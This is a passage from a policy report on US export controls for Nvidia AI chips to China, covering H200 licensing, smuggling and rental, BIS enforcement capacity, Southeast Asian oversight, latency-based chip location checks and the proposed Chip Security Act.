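Legal sales could also take customers from smugglers. In December 2025, the licensed price of an H200 was about 15 percent below the gray-market price, and licensed buyers could expect support from Nvidia.

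### The case against

Representative John Moolenaar answered the argument about Huawei in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. He wrote that Huawei's recent progress depended on chips it obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next product would probably be worse because Chinese factories would have to make it, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. In his view, the controls were working and the total computing power available to each country would decide the race. If so, the H200's age matters little, because a developer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

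Other opponents worried mainly about military use. According to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications". Prosecutors had used the phrase when they announced the Texas smuggling case, which involved H100s and H200s. The announcement came in the same month that Trump approved H200 sales. FDD (2026), a Washington institute that favors strict controls, cites a New York Times report that China's military had tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips. This is evidence of demand, but it is not evidence that a licensed chip reached a military user.

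The rule's conditions on use are its weakest part. BIS says it will routinely confirm exporters' certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but its agents have no authority in China and can't enter a data center there without Chinese cooperation. The laboratory test and the volume cap work because the evidence is in the United States. Nobody outside China can easily tell whether a cloud company in Hangzhou has rented H200s to an undisclosed tenant or passed on a model's weights with a simple file transfer.

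Some lawmakers want Congress to review the licenses. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill by its chairman, Brian Mast, to restrict chip exports to China, despite opposition in the White House. Forkast reports that the bill would give Congress 30 days to block a license and that senators later included it in a draft of the annual defense bill.

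### Smuggling and rental since January 2026

Licensed sales have not visibly undercut smugglers. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Nvidia had planned to charge licensed buyers about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight. A complete server costs more than the module, but not four times as much. A smuggler could therefore make much more profit on each H200 than before the policy changed.

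Prices would hardly have tripled if buyers could get enough licensed H200s. The increase does not show that smugglers moved more chips, however, since prosecutions can also raise prices by reducing the supply. Reuters' sources also said that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. China's import limits may have given buyers a new reason to use such routes, since a company with an American license but no Chinese permission can't bring its chips in openly.

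Maginfra may have used both channels. Trade records show it imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, including over 1,500 at prices typical of advanced AI machines. The records do not identify the chips. If the chips were restricted, BIS licensed a company that was already getting better hardware without a license.

Smugglers also sell hardware that BIS won't license. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan in China by October, and the H200 is a poor substitute for a developer who wants the newest chips. One study found numerical patterns in published Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The developers could have lawfully rented those chips abroad, so the patterns are not necessarily evidence of smuggling.

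Chip rentals do not seem to have fallen either. Datasection, the Japanese company that reportedly rents chips to Tencent, expected its sales through the same intermediary to more than double in the year after the H200 rule. When BIS restricted such rentals in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China".

The investment bank Jefferies predicted that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. Jefferies' estimate may include sales to data centers without Chinese tenants, but even $44 billion is more than four times what licensed sales to China would bring in over a year at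 the October quarter's rate.

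## Inspections, staff and chips that report their location

Limits on chip sales or rentals work only if somebody can find out where the chips are and who is using them. In the US government, this is mainly the job of BIS's enforcement unit. The unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the BIS head's written testimony to a House committee in July. It polices every civilian product under US export control, so AI chips are only part of its work.

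Kessler testified that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The administration asked Congress for much less, requesting $301 million and 669 positions for fiscal 2027, with 65 enforcement officials abroad instead of 25. Most of the new staff would be agents inside the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

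The administration requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, compared with $235 million enacted for 2026 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). Congress may well approve less. The administration had asked for $303 million a year earlier, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so BIS got 78 percent of that request. Even so, its staff abroad grew quickly from only 12 export control officers in June 2025.

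Earlier funding increases did little for chip controls. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but that BIS spent its recent increases mainly on the controls against Russia and a new office for technology supply chains.

### Visits to foreign buyers

BIS calls a visit to a foreign buyer an end-use check. An officer can make one before BIS decides on a license, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026) describes the steps:

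1. An analyst searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky buyers or shipments, and submits a choice for approval.
2. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges the visit with the help of the US embassy.
3. An officer goes to the site, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends a rating.
4. The analyst records the result, and a supervisor decides the rating. "Favorable" means that the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means that the officer found signs of a violation. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or had disappeared.
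5. After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the analyst puts the company on an internal watch list. An unfavorable rating should also lead to an investigation.

The analysts search millions of shipping records, doing much of the work by hand in spreadsheets. AI servers should be easier to find than most goods because they have their own control numbers and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. But the search misses mislabeled servers, and servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia do not appear in American export filings.

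American officers have no police powers abroad, so they can inspect a company only if the host government allows the visit and the company lets them in. In China, BIS needs the commerce ministry's agreement. Under a policy of October 2022, BIS can put a company on its public Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and can move it to the Entity List after another 60 days. The threat of being listed may have increased checks after delivery in China and Hong Kong, which rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023 before falling to 174 in fiscal 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

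Arranging a visit in advance also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as the defendants in the Bangkok case allegedly did with their dummy servers.

### How many checks BIS can make

BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year. The 11 officers and one analyst it had abroad at the time made most of them. If those 12 had made every check, each would have averaged about 125 a year. At that rate, 25 officials could make about 3,100 checks a year, and 65 could make about 8,100.

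The inspector general complained that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items. BIS replied that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or harmless, such as crops. BIS is right that the percentage is a poor measure, especially for AI chips, because a few large buildings hold most of them. One officer working at the average pace could visit each of Malaysia's 55 operating data-center projects twice a year.

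A proper inspection of a data center takes longer than an average visit because the officer has to read serial numbers from the running chips rather than rely on stickers. Even so, the known sites are few enough for a modest staff to cover, though BIS can't inspect sites it doesn't know about.

BIS also has trouble completing its checks. The inspector general reviewed 642 post-delivery checks for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open. Officers had not carried out 23 of them. They had made most of the other 76 visits, but analysts had not closed the files, and half of those files had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, analysts had failed to add Chinese companies with bad results to the watch list. Managers learned of the overdue checks from the auditors. BIS has agreed to monitor them better, which costs far less than hiring 40 more people abroad.

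Informants could tell BIS about warehouses it doesn't know about. The proposed Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay them 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects using their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an article on the Indian news site Mangalorean. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, received a $95 million penalty, according to Kessler's testimony. An informant in a case of that size could receive between $9.5 million and $28.5 million, at least a hundred times the bonus that either Super Micro sales manager in the Taiwanese case reportedly earned. Informants would receive much less for reporting a shell company with no assets, because BIS could never collect the fine.

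### What Malaysia and Singapore can check

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked the United States for a list of the buyers, according to *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* in The Straits Times. The permit Malaysia introduced in July 2025 covers only exports. Importers of AI chips need no license, and data centers do not have to identify their end users.

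People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. If that half ran only eight-chip B200 servers, at 20 kilowatts each with cooling, it could power about 280,000 chips, which would match the computing power of roughly 640,000 H100s. That is close to the 670,000 that IAPS cited for all Chinese use abroad. It is an upper limit, however, because much of the capacity runs ordinary software.

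On 12 November Johari announced that data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the government also wants to know who operates each site. The requirement will cover only chips under US export controls, and the government expects to introduce the bill in Parliament in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

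The two disclosures would be most useful together. Suppose an operator reports importing 8,000 H100s in 1,000 servers. At full power and with cooling, they would need about 14 megawatts. If the building never draws more than 5 megawatts, most of the servers are idle or somewhere else. But a building that draws 14 megawatts may be running other machines, so Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, is right to object that nobody can count chips from electricity use alone. Inspectors would also need the serial numbers, and Johari did not say whether operators must provide them.

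Malaysia also plans to charge data center operators for electricity capacity that they reserve but do not use. Although the policy is not aimed at smugglers, it would make it more expensive for them to use an empty data center as a front.

The law would still leave some hosts poorly informed. According to The Jakarta Post, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that a company that provides only the building may know little about who uses the machines. He suggested a confidential channel for reporting to the authorities.

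Malaysian officials depend on customs papers to trace past shipments. Johari said on 12 November that some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them, but six days later he said he had not yet seen documents to prove it, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Customs officers are now looking for the shipping declarations. A smuggler is unlikely to have declared restricted servers, so the search could miss shipments like the one to Shanghai labeled "storage chassis". Malaysia has also promised to tell data centers not to host or serve companies on the US blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

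Singapore has a different problem, because many of the chips companies buy there never enter the country. Its government said in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, although customers with a Singapore billing address accounted for far more. Port inspectors therefore have little to inspect, and the useful evidence is in contracts, emails and bank accounts. Singapore's police can obtain those, but they need the supplier's records to show that a buyer lied.

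In the Megaspeed case, the United States could get Nvidia's sales records, Singapore could get Megaspeed's own papers, and Malaysia had the customs files and the buildings. Singapore said it had received little help from the United States, and Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that neither country had made a formal request. If these accounts are accurate, the three governments investigated or watched the same company for well over a year without combining their information.

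### How many smuggled chips reach China?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling to China in June 2025. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. They started from reported deals and sellers, and had to make assumptions about unreported trade.

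The median is commercially plausible. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, 140,000 chips would cost about $5.3 billion, or under 5 percent of Nvidia's data-center sales in the year to January 2025. But the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so citing the median alone makes the estimate look much more certain than it is. The estimate also predates the prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 and most sales of Blackwell chips.

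The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in about three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the trade. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* gives a far smaller figure from C4ADS, the Washington research group, which found $13.4 million of A100s, H100s and related chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the informants' bill, says reports have identified at least eight networks with deals above $100 million each.

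The table converts these values into chips at $300,000 per eight-chip server, except for the Financial Times figure, which is converted at the late-2025 Chinese price of $570,000. The prosecutions row adds up the alleged shipments in the Super Micro, Lui, Texas and Taiwanese cases, with loose chips in the Texas case valued at an assumed $30,000 each.

| Evidence | Period | Approximate number of chips |
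|---|---|---|
| CNAS estimate | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | Three months in 2025 | At least 14,000 |
| Eight networks cited by Rounds' office | Not given | At least 21,000 |
| Four prosecutions | 2023 to 2026 | 22,000 to 28,000 |
| C4ADS trade records | 2022 to 2025 | A few hundred |

The C4ADS figure is so low because trade records identify a chip only if somebody declared it. The prosecutions give a better minimum, although some allegations are still unproven and the Texas figure includes attempted exports. Estimates from dealers' claims can be too high, because two brokers may advertise the same server, and perhaps neither has it.

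A better method would be to count the chips sold, subtract those shown to be running in permitted places, and investigate the rest. This requires a cheap way to locate each chip.

### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

A location test measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby.

1. During production, the manufacturer stores a secret digital key in the chip and keeps a matching public key that can check the chip's signatures.
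2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid one shows that the answer came from that chip's key, and the random number shows that nobody prepared the answer in advance.
5. The server calculates the greatest distance the message could have traveled.

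Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometers per millisecond

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the sender. It may be much closer, because cables wind and routers add delay. A cheater can easily make the chip seem farther away but can't make the signal return sooner.

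Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. The round trip takes at least three milliseconds. It would take at least 38 from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, and about 20 from Hainan Island, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory. An answer within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out both Shanghai and Hainan, and the examiner doesn't need the chip's exact address.

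The test is less useful near a border. Hanoi is under 150 kilometers from China, so a server there would have to receive the chip's answer within about 1.5 milliseconds, and an ordinary network delay could make a chip fail even if it is where it should be. Using several servers in different cities can narrow down the location, but only if some are close to the chip.

### How the test can fail

Radio signals travel through air about 1.5 times as fast as light in fiber. A cautious examiner would therefore assume 300 kilometers per millisecond, which raises the 1,000 kilometers in the example to 1,500. A measurement from Singapore could still rule out Hainan, but with less margin.

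A thief who extracts a chip's secret key could have another machine answer from a permitted location, so the protection depends on how well the manufacturer hides the key. If each theft takes an expert days of work on a single chip, smuggling thousands this way is impractical, but a single flaw that exposed every key would defeat the system. The chip also has to sign the number in protected hardware, because the server's owner can alter ordinary software.

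If a smuggler disconnects the chip, the test produces no location, and someone has to find out whether the chip is in China, broken, or in a laboratory that keeps its machines off the internet. Location checks therefore don't replace inspectors, but inspectors can use them to decide where to go. The checks can also run every day, so a server that left Malaysia in May would be missing from the records that month. In the Bangkok case, by contrast, the Commerce Department visited about seven months after the alleged shipments.

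### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already offers a program, Fleet Intelligence, that customers install on their servers to monitor the chips' temperature, workload and condition. It also estimates the chips' location from network delays and other data, according to Tom's Hardware. NVIDIA (2026) promoted the product in May mainly as a way to manage large numbers of chips.

Nvidia's monitoring software was voluntary at first. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because an operator could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according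 to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed's affiliates alone may have imported about that many, and Nvidia has sold far more. Nvidia has set no public deadline or penalty. The software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and newer chips, but apparently not of the older Hopper generation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Hopper includes the H100 and H200, which appear in most of the American smuggling cases.

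It is also unclear how much of the location data Nvidia will see. TecnoAndroid says the data goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, while Tom's Hardware says Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's data. If customers only have to show the data during a BIS audit, the software will make audits faster but won't alert anyone on the day a server disappears. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia has meanwhile taken a cruder precaution and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

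### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro case.

The committee's text leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, although people often describe the bill as a tracking mandate. Regular audits at the customer's site would count, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). A company's written assurance might also count, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does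 not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the department could waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. A lenient Commerce Department could therefore accept something close to the certificates and inspections that Nvidia's customers have already faked.

Rehman, who says they have no legal training, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which an operator could predict. The objection is sound, and surprise visits would be better, although the host country would have to allow them.

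The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia now requires location software from some of its own customers, so it can hardly argue that rough location checks are impossible. The "untested" objection is fairer, since nobody has published a large trial against operators trying to cheat.

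The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for more than half a century. If the president signs it in December and the one-year deadline stays in the text, the department might not require any mechanism until the end of 2027. The defense bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and contains provisions on remote access.

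### Security and Chinese distrust

Some critics fear that hackers could misuse any feature that lets a chip report to an outside server. The risk depends on what the feature can do. Signing a random number reveals nothing about the customer's programs and gives nobody control over the chip. A remote off switch would be far more dangerous, because a criminal or hostile government that gained access could shut down a hospital's computers or a rival's data center. Fleet Intelligence has no such switch, according to Jacobs, and Nvidia publishes the program's code so that customers can examine it. Hackers would still have reason to steal a central list of where the world's AI chips are.

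Chinese buyers may not believe these assurances. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. A legal tracking requirement would give Chinese officials another argument for choosing Huawei's chips.

That is a real drawback for licensed sales of the H200 to China. It matters little for Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company may buy anyway. For those chips, the burden falls on honest customers in countries such as Malaysia and Germany, who would have to let an American company or agency check their equipment. Some of them may also prefer another supplier, though for now few suppliers can match Nvidia.

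### Why location does not identify the tenant

INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, uses 2,304 chips in Jakarta. A location test would not detect this, because the chips are where Indosat said they would be. To detect a rental, an investigator needs information about the customer, and how much of it the host has depends on what the host sells.

| What the host provides | What it can normally observe | What it may not know |
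|---|---|---|
| Floor space and electricity | Power use, deliveries, visitors | Who logs in, how many chips are working |
| Whole servers | The account holder, the number of chips and hours, network addresses, volume of data | The tenant's programs and data, the tenant's own customers |
| A managed AI platform | Also the size and length of a training run | Who receives the finished model |

**Ownership records** are the obvious first check, because the November 2026 rule depends on where the tenant or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A company register may list only the directors and the immediate shareholder. The Chinese developer whose engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives had a local company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The host would have had to ask who owned that parent, and then ask for proof. Even a complete ownership chart does not show a company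 that controls the tenant through a contract or a loan.

**Payment data** can reveal funding sources that an ownership chart omits. At $3 per chip per hour, a tenant that uses 757 H100s, just under the rule's threshold, pays about $20 million a year. The developer in Malaysia rented about 300 servers, which would cost about $5 million a month at the same rate. A newly registered company in Kuala Lumpur can't pay that much unless someone sends it the money, and its bank can see who does. But a host usually sees only the account that pays the invoice. If an intermediary such as NowNaw pays from its own account, the host needs the intermediary's records too. Chinese funding doesn't prove that a tenant is Chinese, since a Malaysian startup may have a Chinese investor.

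**Usage records** show how much computing a tenant receives. The host can log the number of chips, the hours and the load, and Fleet Intelligence already records how heavily the chips and the links between them are used. From these figures the host can tell whether a tenant has exceeded the threshold or is probably training a large model, but not whether an account holder in Tokyo is passing the results to Shenzhen. Login addresses help a little, but a tenant can connect through a computer in another country, and an honest Japanese engineer may log in while visiting Shanghai.

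All these records reduce tenants' privacy. A competitor can infer from a sudden rise in usage that a company is preparing a new model. Some of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Google, also develop AI models, so their tenants have good reason not to let them read programs or training data. A host could instead report only the tenant's identity, owners, source of payment and total computing power, and let an independent auditor examine the details if something looks wrong. The government could exempt small customers, since someone who rents a single eight-chip server is less than one-ninetieth of the way to the threshold.

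A dishonest host can falsify its own logs, so an auditor should compare them with records that the host does not control. These include the electricity company's records of the building's power use, bank records of who paid, and Nvidia's records of which chips it sold. In the Taiwanese case, an employee of the data-center company allegedly helped the buyers, but bank statements could still have shown that Chinese money funded the order.

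Strict checks will also produce false alarms. A Singapore company may have a Chinese founder, Chinese investors and customers in China without being headquartered there. If hosts turn away everyone with a Chinese name or bank account to avoid trouble with BIS, they will refuse many lawful customers. A careful front company with a Malaysian director and a Dubai bank account may still get through.
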